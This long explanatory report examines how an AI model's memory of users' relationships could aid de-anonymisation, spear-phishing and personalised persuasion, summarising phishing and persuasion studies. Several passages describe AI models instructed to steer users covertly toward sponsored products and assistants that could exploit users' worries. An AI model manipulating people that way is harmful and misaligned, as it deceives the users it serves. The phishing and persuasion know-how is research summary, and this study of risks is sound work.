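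If Muse's four million users all lived in the United States, they would make up a little over 1% of the population. At 1%, a person with 150 contacts, a common estimate of how many meaningful relationships people can maintain, has a 78% chance of knowing at least one user and a 44% chance of knowing at least two. Friends tend to take up new products together, so users are not a random sample, and some people will appear in a dozen graphs while others appear in none. Not every user will have mentioned every contact, so these figures are better read as upper estimates. Still, an assistant that 1% of people use could already have pages on a large share of non-users in more than one user's graph.

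Pooling would also make the pages more accurate. Ana's assistant has only guessed that Nina is the "N" who owes Joel 800. If Joel has a Muse account too, his graph may record that he lent the money to Nadia. Combining the two graphs would then show that Nadia owes the money, not Nina. Much of the uncertainty in relationship graphs comes from having only one person's side of a story, and a pool would often contain both sides. Comparing graphs would also help identify ties between non-users, which Horvát and colleagues could only infer from contact lists.

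Removing names from a pooled graph would do little to protect the people in it, because the graph could be matched to a named network containing many of the same people. Meta already has such a network from Facebook and Instagram, and outsiders can collect parts of one from public pages. Narayanan and Shmatikov identified people by matching two services that overlapped far less, and they used only the links, whereas a relationship graph would also include labels such as "sister" and "employer". They found that randomly adding and deleting links reduced the number of people their method identified, but the method still worked on a large scale.

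Some data could be pooled without anyone opening the machines. The queries that leave a machine can include parts of a page, and Axios reported that Meta can use these queries unless the user opts out. Sheasha writes that Muse also sends out limited telemetry, the automatic reports that software makes about its own operation. Nina's colleague, her former boyfriend and Ana might each send a different part of what their assistants hold about her. There is no evidence that Meta connects such fragments, and opting out reduces what it could connect. But only the users can opt out, so Nina would need all three of them to do it.

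The encryption Meta has promised would stop its staff from combining the stored pages without the users' cooperation. If Ana left the option off because she reasonably thought she had little to hide, she would also be deciding for Nina and everyone else who has a page on Ana's machine.

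## Phishing in a friend's name, from a university experiment to language models

A thief who has Ana's relationship graph can use it to write to the people it describes. In phishing, a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy in a message to get a password, money or a click on a harmful link. Spear-phishing targets one particular person, using facts about that person.

A thief could use a stolen graph to work out whom to impersonate, what to mention and when to write. To deceive Nina, the thief might pose as Joel, bring up the 800, and choose a week when she is worn out from night shifts. The evidence that using a friend's name works is strong, but the evidence on personal details is more mixed, and researchers have hardly studied timing.

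### The Indiana experiment

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University sent students aged 18 to 24 phishing emails that appeared to come from their friends (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005, *Social Phishing*). To find the friendships, they used software that copied public pages from social network sites and built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They then compared the database with the university's address book to make sure that everyone they targeted was a student there.

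Each email used a friend's name and linked to a page that asked for the recipient's university username and password. The page's web address clearly didn't belong to the university. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system without storing it, so they counted only people who gave away a working password. Most later studies count clicks, which are easier to get.

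Of the 487 students who heard from an apparent friend, 349 (72%) gave their password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who heard from a stranger. The control group was small, but even at the unfavourable ends of both margins of error, the friend's name roughly tripled the success rate. The wording was the same in both groups, so the experiment tested only the choice of whom to impersonate.

In another part of the experiment, a coding error sent 260 students a garbled message that was not addressed to them and that they had supposedly started themselves. Even so, 53% of them gave their passwords.

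The 72% is probably too high for most people today. The researchers chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and few people in 2005 had received much training about phishing. Messages from strangers can also succeed more often than they did in the control group. Schneier on Security's *Spear Phishing Attacks* (2017) quotes a study in which Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent over 1,200 students a link to party pictures from a person who did not exist. The link was clicked by 20% of those who received it by email and 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook. Sixteen percent thought they might know the sender, so an attacker without a relationship graph can sometimes still pass for an acquaintance.

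### The dispute that followed

None of the Indiana students had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee waived consent because warning people would have changed the result. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment to everyone and opened a blog for comments, which received 440 posts in three days. Most were supportive, but some critics called the study unethical, illegal or fraudulent and wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. The researchers closed the blog after struggling to remove abusive posts, some from outsiders attacking the students who had complained.

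According to the later journal version of *Social Phishing*, 30 of the 1,731 people involved complained to the campus support centre and seven asked the researchers to exclude them. So few complaints are weak evidence that the rest didn't mind. Nobody who posted on the blog admitted to having given away a password, and people too embarrassed to admit it may also have been too embarrassed to complain.

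The total includes 810 people whose names the researchers had used as senders. Some learned of it from puzzled friends and thought their computers had a virus. Joel would be in the same position if a thief wrote to Nina in his name. Many targets assumed the researchers had broken into their email or address books, because they did not realise a stranger could read their lists of friends.

### Writing from a real account

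A criminal who takes over a friend's account can send phishing emails from the friend's real address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Ho, Cidon and colleagues looked for such cases in 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018, and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails. The organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security firm that took part in the research.

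Attackers used 17 of these accounts to take over at least 23 more. The emails had reached nearly 42,000 colleagues of the accounts' owners, so the attackers gained about one new account for every 1,800 colleagues. The researchers counted a takeover only if the new account then sent similar phishing emails, so the true rate is probably higher, but it is still far below 72%.

One likely reason is that most attackers made little use of what they had stolen. Only 44 of the 154 accounts wrote to a large share of the owner's recent contacts. Of 180 batches of emails, 13 mentioned anything specific to the recipient or the organisation, and three addressed recipients by name. The others mostly used stock stories about a shared document or a problem with an account. Ho and colleagues suggest that simple messages may have worked well enough that tailoring them was not worth the effort. This was reasonable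 in 2018, because a person had to do the tailoring.

### Language models do the research

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, showed how easy it had become to tailor phishing emails to individuals. Their 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers' software searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

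The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary spam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates. With groups this small, one person's click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points.

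This result was widely relevant because an automated email cost about four cents, while the same work by hand took 34 minutes. It is weaker evidence that personal detail makes phishing more effective. The human experts sent their whole group one email offering research work that would suit almost any student, and it did as well as emails written from individual profiles. An offer that fits the recipient's situation may be enough, even if the sender knows little else about them.

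For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so they may have been unusually careful. The emails came from templates rather than research on each recipient, so the study is evidence of older people's exposure to AI-written phishing but doesn't show how useful a relationship graph would be to an attacker.

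### The newest trials

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of personalised phishing, which covered 7,741 staff of a German university. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the staff. Language models turned the results into profiles, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote the emails.

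About 10% of the people who received these personalised emails clicked, compared with 3.9% of those who received generic ones. The paper describes this as almost tripling the click rate, but most people in the generic group had no public information online, and such people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. The comparable figure for personalised emails is 10.4%. On this fairer comparison, personal details raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8.

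A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same invented senders, got 24% of them to click. The models in the trial were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a criminal with a leading model from late 2026 could probably get closer to the human result. The staff had also received phishing training and knew a test was coming. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written messages of the kind sent from hijacked accounts, in an earlier trial with about 9,000 staff at an American university. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, the AI's messages could match the human ones, but neither kind was personalised.

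Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested details closer to those in a relationship graph. They asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o wrote emails using different amounts of this information, and the participants chose what they would do with each one. When an email used only the employer's name, participants chose to open the link 31.9% of the time. Adding their own name and job title raised this to 36.4%, adding their duties barely changed it (36.3%), and adding the coworker and the project raised it to 43.0%.

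The respondents were answering a survey about emails they knew were fake, so the differences between the levels mean more than the percentages themselves. The researchers chose a survey because a real trial would have put coworkers' names into deceptive emails at actual workplaces. The study tested what to mention in an email rather than whom to impersonate. None of the emails posed as the coworker, and 300 of the 358 written with the coworker's name available had another person mention the coworker in passing.

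Wrong details made the emails less convincing. A third of the participants' comments about personal details were negative, usually because something did not match their work. One email, for example, referred to lesson plans, but the recipient didn't write any. In a smaller trial for a thesis, Maroni (2026) also found that a message needed the recipient's correct name to stay credible, and that a relevant topic made a decisive difference to clicks. An attacker who relies on a stolen graph would repeat the assistant's mistakes. If the graph says Nina owes Joel 800 when it is Nadia who owes him, a message asking Nina for the money would make her suspicious.

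### Nobody has tested when to write

The table separates what the studies tested from what they merely held fixed or observed.

| Study | Whom to impersonate | What to mention | When to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Tested, friend against stranger | Same text for both groups | Not tested |
| Ho and colleagues | Observed, with real accounts | Observed, rarely tailored | Observed, mostly the owner's usual hours |
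| Heiding and colleagues | Not tested | Tested, but other things differed too | All sent around midday |
| Heiding and Lermen | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | Invented senders | Tested | All sent in working hours |
| Francia and colleagues | Left to the model | Tested | Not tested |

In Ho and colleagues' data, most attackers sent messages at times when the account's owner normally did. The attackers may simply have lived in a nearby time zone, and the researchers did not measure whether the timing helped them.

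The hour a message is sent probably matters less than what is happening in someone's life at the time. A relationship graph also records such events, including a move, an illness or an unpaid loan. A request for the 800 would seem natural the week after Nina promised to repay it, but odd a year after she had. An experiment could test this by sending the same message before and after such an event, but it would have to deceive people at a difficult moment, and an ethics committee might well refuse.

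Field reports do not show whether criminals already work this way. Francia and colleagues point out that some industry reports count complaints, others confirmed incidents and others breaches, so they cannot reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

### How far one theft could spread

If a thief deceives one of Ana's contacts who also has an assistant, the thief may get a second relationship graph with more people to deceive. Suppose each compromised user exposes k contacts, the thief deceives a share p of them, and a share q of those people have an assistant that the thief can steal from. Then

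new cases per case = k × p × q

If the result, R, is below 1, each round of thefts is smaller than the one before, and a single theft leads to 1/(1 − R) thefts in total, counting the first. If R is above 1, the thefts multiply until the thief starts to run out of new people.

For a first guess, let k be 150 and q be 1%, the figures used earlier to estimate how many people know a Muse user, and let p be 10%, from the German trial. R is then 0.15. A hundred thefts lead to 15 more, those lead to about two more, and so on, for a total of 118. The table uses other guesses.

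| Scenario | k | p | q | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 150 | 10% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Thief writes only to close contacts | 50 | 10% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Generic messages | 150 | 4% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Success rate from Indiana | 150 | 72% | 1% | 1.08 |
| Ten times as many people have such assistants | 150 | 10% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Nearly a third of people have them | 150 | 10% | 30% | 4.5 |
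| The same, with the takeover rate from hijacked work accounts | 150 | 0.055% | 30% | 0.02 |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles R, so the least certain one, p, matters most. Its measured values, from one in 1,800 to 72%, differ by a factor of about 1,300. Plausible values of k differ by a factor of perhaps six, and q could grow thirtyfold if these assistants became common. Small errors also matter more as R approaches 1, because the number of cases per initial theft rises from two at an R of 0.5 to ten at an R of 0.9.

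Two things would push the true figure below these estimates. Clicking on a link does not by itself give anyone access to an assistant, so p should be lower than the click rate. Friends also share many friends, so a thief would soon be writing to people who had already received a message or a warning. On the other hand, friends tend to adopt the same products, so q would be higher among a user's contacts than in the general population.

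As a rough check, the 154 hijacked work accounts led to at least 23 others, which also happens to give an R of about 0.15. Nearly every colleague had an account worth stealing, so q was close to 1, and the spread stayed low because few people fell for the messages. Attackers who used the contents of each mailbox might have fooled many more people.

A theft can do a lot of harm even if it doesn't spread. Under the first guess, the thief deceives 15 of Ana's contacts, who could lose money or a password even though most likely none of them has an assistant to steal from. The chance of being one of those 15 matters more to Nina than whether R is above 1.

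### Do public profiles already give attackers enough?

A criminal may not need to steal a graph for these attacks. The Indiana researchers took friendship data from public pages, and the software in the 2024 study usually needed only two to five web sources to write a useful profile. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes attacks built from public social media data, though for ethical reasons the emails were not tested on their targets, and other readers rated how suspicious they seemed. More information may not help the attacker. In the German trial, people with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personalised emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else.

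Czybik and colleagues attribute this last result to their models, which paraphrased long profiles more and kept fewer concrete facts, making the emails vaguer. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as people with short profiles did, which supports this explanation over the possibility that they are more careful. A better model, or a page already sorted under headings like Muse's, could remove this obstacle, so the result is weak evidence that rich data will stay useless to criminals.

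Public information also leaves many people out. The search found nothing on 3,731 of the 7,741 staff, or 48%. A determined attacker would have found more, because the researchers checked only the first five results for each email address and left out sites that are harder to copy, such as LinkedIn and Facebook. But these were university employees, whose work tends to put them online. Someone like Nina, who works shifts for a small employer, may have almost no public profile but a full page in her sister's assistant.

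Public pages are a good source of job titles, employers and sometimes lists of friends, but they rarely mention a private loan or which sister confides in which. In the survey of American workers, the coworker and the shared project accounted for more than half of the total rise in willingness to click, and a stranger would have trouble finding either online.

No study has compared messages based on a stolen relationship graph with messages based on public data about the same people. On present evidence, a stolen graph would help least with impersonation, the technique with the largest measured effect, because a thief can often find a friend's name in public. It would help more with personal details to mention, which have produced modest measured gains, and with timing, for which nobody has measured a gain. It would help most against people who have kept themselves off the internet.

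### Defences

Spam filters do badly against messages written for one person. The German university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 of the trial's emails, and the researchers had to exempt their server from it so that all the emails would arrive. Language models may be better at detecting such messages. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so a false alarm rate of 10%, which would be too high for practical use, could easily have gone unnoticed.

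Ho and colleagues' detector caught 87% of attacks with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. It worked partly because hijacked accounts usually write to many people at once. A thief who had read Ana's graph could send Nina a single message, which would look much more like ordinary mail.

Sender authentication, in which software verifies that a message comes from the stated address, would have stopped much of the Indiana experiment. Heiding and Lermen recommend it because a fraudulent message and an honest one can have identical text. But it does not stop messages sent from a real account that someone else has taken over. The attack on Muse in November 2026 reached the credentials for connected accounts, so a criminal who repeated it could have written to Nina from Ana's actual address.

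Confirming a request through another channel works in both cases, as long as the channel really is separate. Among the hijacked work accounts, 107 received at least one reply to their phishing emails, and in 27 of them the attacker wrote back to reassure the person who had asked. Nina should therefore ring Joel on a number she already has, not one in the message. Ana should not ask her assistant for a number if someone may have altered its memory.

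This advice is sound but harder to follow on the subjects that a relationship graph covers best. People will readily ring a colleague about a strange invoice, but ringing a friend to ask whether he really wants his money back is embarrassing, and a thief who knows about the loan can count on that. It may help if families and friends agree in advance to confirm all requests for money by phone, so that a call doesn't seem like an accusation.

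Limiting the damage from a successful deception also makes sense. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so that a password alone doesn't open an account. For assistants, this would reduce the share of deceived people whose graphs a thief can reach, and R would fall in proportion. A second proof would not help Nina if the message had asked her for 800 instead of a password.

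## Experiments on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

Phishing deceives people about who is writing or where a link leads. Someone who knows a lot about Nina could also try to influence her openly, with an argument, a sales pitch or an appeal to her sense of duty. Personalised persuasion means fitting the content to what the persuader knows about the recipient. Language models have made this easy, because they can write a different message for each of a million people. Two large experiments from 2025 seem to disagree about how much personalisation helps.

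### Ten minutes against GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far the ratings moved towards the opponent's side.

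People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without those facts. This comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal information. The odds were also 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human when neither had personal facts, although that difference could easily be chance. Other researchers have still treated the 81.2% figure as a measure of what personal information adds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as confirming the size of a "decisive factor".

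The effect of the personal information is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it, which was 48.7%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the significance was due to a calculation error. The corrected 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

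Humans who received the same six facts were slightly less persuasive than those who did not, though this difference too could be due to chance. They had to read the facts and work out how to use them while being timed.

### What 81% higher odds means

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and people often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, meaning that they choose 4 or 5 on the scale. Their odds are 30/70, or 0.429. An increase of 81.2% multiplies this by 1.812, which gives 0.777. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

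0.777 / 1.777 = 43.7%

In this case, "81% higher odds" means a rise of 13.7 percentage points, from 30% to 43.7%. GPT-4 without the personal information would have reached 34.3%, so the information accounts for 9.4 of those points. These figures depend on the starting percentage, as the table shows.

| Agree after debating a human | After GPT-4 without the facts | After GPT-4 with the facts | Added by the facts |
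|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 34.3% | 43.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 9.5 points |
| 70% | 74.0% | 80.9% | 6.9 points |

The figures in the last column are only best estimates. In the second row, the confidence interval runs from a loss of just under one point to a gain of 20.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This appears to be the odds ratio of 1.812 expressed as a percentage (1.812/2.812 = 64.4%) rather than a separate finding.

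Few people changed their minds dramatically. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, found that people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on average on the five-point scale. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information moved 0.14 points towards it. Part of GPT-4's apparent success therefore came from not hardening people's views.

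### Nineteen models and 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation, so the results are differences in points on that scale.

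The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations, along with each participant's initial rating, reasons, and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model with the same information picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

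Personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of using it added more than one point in any experiment. Several other changes had a larger effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
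| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

When told to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Presenting a lot of apparent evidence persuades people even when the model has no information about them. The evidence doesn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

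### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If ratings in the British study had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a guess, a gain of 0.43 points is equivalent to raising the odds by roughly 3%. That is within the corrected confidence interval from the debates. With only 150 debates for each type of opponent, Salvi and colleagues could not have distinguished such a small effect from zero. Doing so reliably would take tens of thousands of people in each group.

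The study designs may also have made personal facts more useful in the debates than in the British study. GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to the debates to one or two sentences, so its choice of argument mattered, while the models in the British study could try one argument after another. Participants in the British study were also discussing their own opinions, so even a model with no personal information soon learned what they thought. People in the debates argued a side assigned at random, so what they wrote was a poor guide to what they believed, and six demographic facts may have been the best clue GPT-4 had.

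These explanations are conjectures, but they fit the observation that GPT-4's writing style in the debates was much the same with and without the personal information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the information to choose which issues to raise.

The British result deserves more weight on whether basic personal facts help a model change political opinions, because it is far more precise and comes from many models. It doesn't show that personalisation fails everywhere. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024). Some of those studies measured how persuasive people found a message, which is a weaker test than whether it changed their minds. *Sensed but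 Not Told* (2026) points out that these two measures often give different results, and still describes the evidence on personalisation as divided.

Pooling the existing studies does not settle whether personal information makes AI more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found almost no overall difference between language models and humans, though results varied with the model, conversation design and subject. This comparison does not show what personal information adds, and models have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found an advantage for AI, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that models wrote better donation appeals than humans did across levels of personalisation. An AI's advantage over a human persuader does not seem to depend on knowing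 much about the target.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Assistants such as Muse can draw on months of conversations, which are very different from a list of six facts. The closest trial so far is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells an assistant with memory. They had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's started afresh each day.

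People in all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days passed, and memory made no detectable difference to either. In a test at the end, memory also did not make people more willing to accept impossible suggestions from the model. With memory, they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for how many they made.

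After the first session, people in both personalised groups reported being less inclined to take the model's advice than people in the third group. The memory group's model had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise probably caused the difference. The researchers suggest that a model may come across as presumptuous if it seems to know someone too soon. The gap narrowed over the five days.

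The number of personal details people revealed also grew faster in the memory group, though participants did not report that their conversations were more intimate. If the same happens with real assistants, memory would help fill a relationship graph with facts about people like Nina.

This study tested advice rather than persuasion, since the model had no position to argue for. It also excluded inferences about the participants, and the researchers note that email archives and calendars might have different effects. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that memory strengthens an AI's influence by letting themes recur and develop across conversations, an effect that would take longer than five days to show.

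*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with an AI in four weekly conversations. University College London has registered a trial, *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, to test whether chatbots that remember people's political views end up confirming them. The trial is due to finish in September 2027.

Developers are already designing AI memory for sales. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance sales agent that records how persuadable each customer persona is, which tactics worked and how the persona negotiated. Before replying, the agent retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from earlier experience. Muse keeps a much simpler record of the same kind, noting which nudges a user responds to.

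### Nobody has tested knowledge of relationships

No published trial appears to have given a model information about a person's relationships and then tested whether this made it better at persuading that person. Akbulut and colleagues' model remembered what people had said about their friends and families, but it wasn't used to persuade them of anything. The closest study is the survey of American workers in which phishing emails mentioned a coworker and a shared project, but it measured how willing people said they were to open a link.

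Demographic facts are a poor substitute for the particular obligations and worries that a relationship graph records. A model told only that Ana is, say, a 34-year-old woman with a degree can predict what people like her tend to think, but many of them think something else. A persuader could use the graph to learn whom Ana wants to please, whom she feels she has let down, and which week she is likely to feel it most.

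Suppose a travel company wants Ana to book a weekend at a spa. A model with her demographic details might write that busy professionals deserve a break. If it also had her relationship graph, it could write that Nina has been working nights for weeks and rarely asks for anything, and that a weekend away together might mean a lot to her. Everything in the second message might be true, and Ana might be glad of the suggestion, but she might also spend money she had meant to save because not booking would now feel unkind.

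The trials measured opinions on public questions such as school uniforms, where participants had little at stake and nobody to disappoint. A relationship graph would matter more for personal decisions, such as whether to lend money, buy a present, visit a parent or forgive a friend. A small effect on political opinions is weak evidence about the effect on such decisions.

Even so, the effect may not be large. Ana might find the message about Nina intrusive, and a wrong detail could put her off, as in the phishing survey.

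Researchers could directly test whether personal information makes a model more persuasive by recruiting pairs of friends who both agree to take part. For each pair, the model would receive demographic facts, an account of the friendship, or no personal information. It would then recommend a present for one friend to buy the other with real money. If half of the buyers would follow the recommendation without personal information, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take about 1,600 pairs in each group.

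### Close friends and the 2010 election

The best evidence that social ties matter for persuasion comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, a button to click after voting and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 others saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw nothing. Bond, Fariss and colleagues then looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records for their 2012 paper, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

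People who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout, so the faces seem to have caused the increase.

The message also affected the friends of those who saw it. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers counted the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends. Messages to the other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on whether the person voted.

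Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect is wide, from roughly 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. But Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

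These effects are tiny for any one person. The experiment tested whether people would do something most of them already approved of, not whether seeing a friend's face can change someone's opinion. Facebook also chose the faces at random and did not tailor the wording to individuals.

Even so, the result suggests that a persuader might gain more by using a relationship graph to choose the right messenger than by using it to improve the argument. Phishing with a friend's name exploits the same kind of trust, but here the friends were real and had voted. Facebook had to estimate closeness by counting interactions. An assistant with a relationship graph may have been told outright that Nina confides in Ana, so someone who wanted to influence Nina could focus on convincing Ana and rely on Ana to persuade her.

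### Who would do the persuading

A relationship graph is worth different things to different persuaders, and not all of them can get at it.

| Persuader | Access to the graph | Likely aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its assistant reads the graph every day | Purchases that earn it money, or more use of the assistant | Users may leave if they find out |
| Advertiser | Usually none, but it can pay the provider for recommendations | Sales | Needs the provider's cooperation |
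| Political campaign | Usually none | Votes, donations and signatures | Has to reach very many people |
| Intruder | A stolen copy | Money or passwords from a few people | Has to avoid attention |

Campaigns can persuade people without a relationship graph. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, so the influence isn't limited to survey answers. A campaign would probably gain more from a better model than from stolen notes about a voter, unless it wanted to recruit a relative to talk to that voter.

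The provider is in the strongest position to persuade the user because it doesn't have to steal any information, and the user already trusts its assistant and asks it for advice. Meta's promised encryption wouldn't stop the company from persuading Ana, because her assistant would still read Nina's page and Meta would write the assistant's instructions.

### What a provider stands to gain

AI models are expensive to run, and income has not kept up with use. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) argues that this makes advertising attractive to AI companies, some of which are experimenting with sponsored content after calling advertising in chats a "last resort". Meta's planned transaction fees would also give it a reason to persuade Ana to buy, because it would earn nothing if she decided not to.

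To test the effect of such an incentive, the researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models from around the end of 2025. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted.

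| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

One book in five was sponsored, so choosing at random would result in a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chat format alone made little difference. Instructing the AI to persuade roughly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, and labels did little to reduce that share.

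The models did this in a single session, without a relationship graph. They often personalised their pitches, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them dully. Because the models chose their own tactics, this is a correlation. The books were also cheap, and participants did not have to pay for them, so people might resist more when buying a car. But a real company would promote products that suited the customer, which could work better than promoting books at random.

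### Would manipulation cost a provider its users?

People usually reply that a provider would be foolish to manipulate users, because its business depends on their trust. Users who caught their assistant manipulating them could stop using it and might warn their friends.

The e-book experiment gives this reply some support. When participants learned what the researchers had done, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose model had tried to persuade them, and by only 1.2 points in the search group. This suggests that people mind being steered more when it happens in conversation. But only about a third had wanted to keep the book before the explanation, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. Without the explanation, most would never have known they had been steered, since only 22% of those whose model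 openly tried to persuade them noticed any bias.

The provider's calculation can be written as a simple inequality. Let g be the extra income per user from steering, q the chance of exposure, s the share of users who would then leave, and V what a user is worth. Steering pays if

g > q × s × V

For example, suppose a user is worth $100 a year, steering adds $5, and one in seven users would leave after exposure. Steering is then profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 35%. The one in seven is a rough stand-in, and the other numbers are invented. Leaving an assistant is harder than giving up a book, because the user may lose everything it has learned about their life. But a scandal could also bring lawsuits and put off new customers, which the formula leaves out.

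The chance of exposure depends on the provider's method. An explicit instruction to favour certain products would be risky for Meta in particular, because outsiders obtained Muse's instructions within a month of its launch. A provider could get a similar result without a written instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by having a second model choose the replies most likely to change people's minds. A company that selected replies or trained its assistant to increase completed purchases might end up with one that exploits Ana's worries about her sister, even if nobody intended it.

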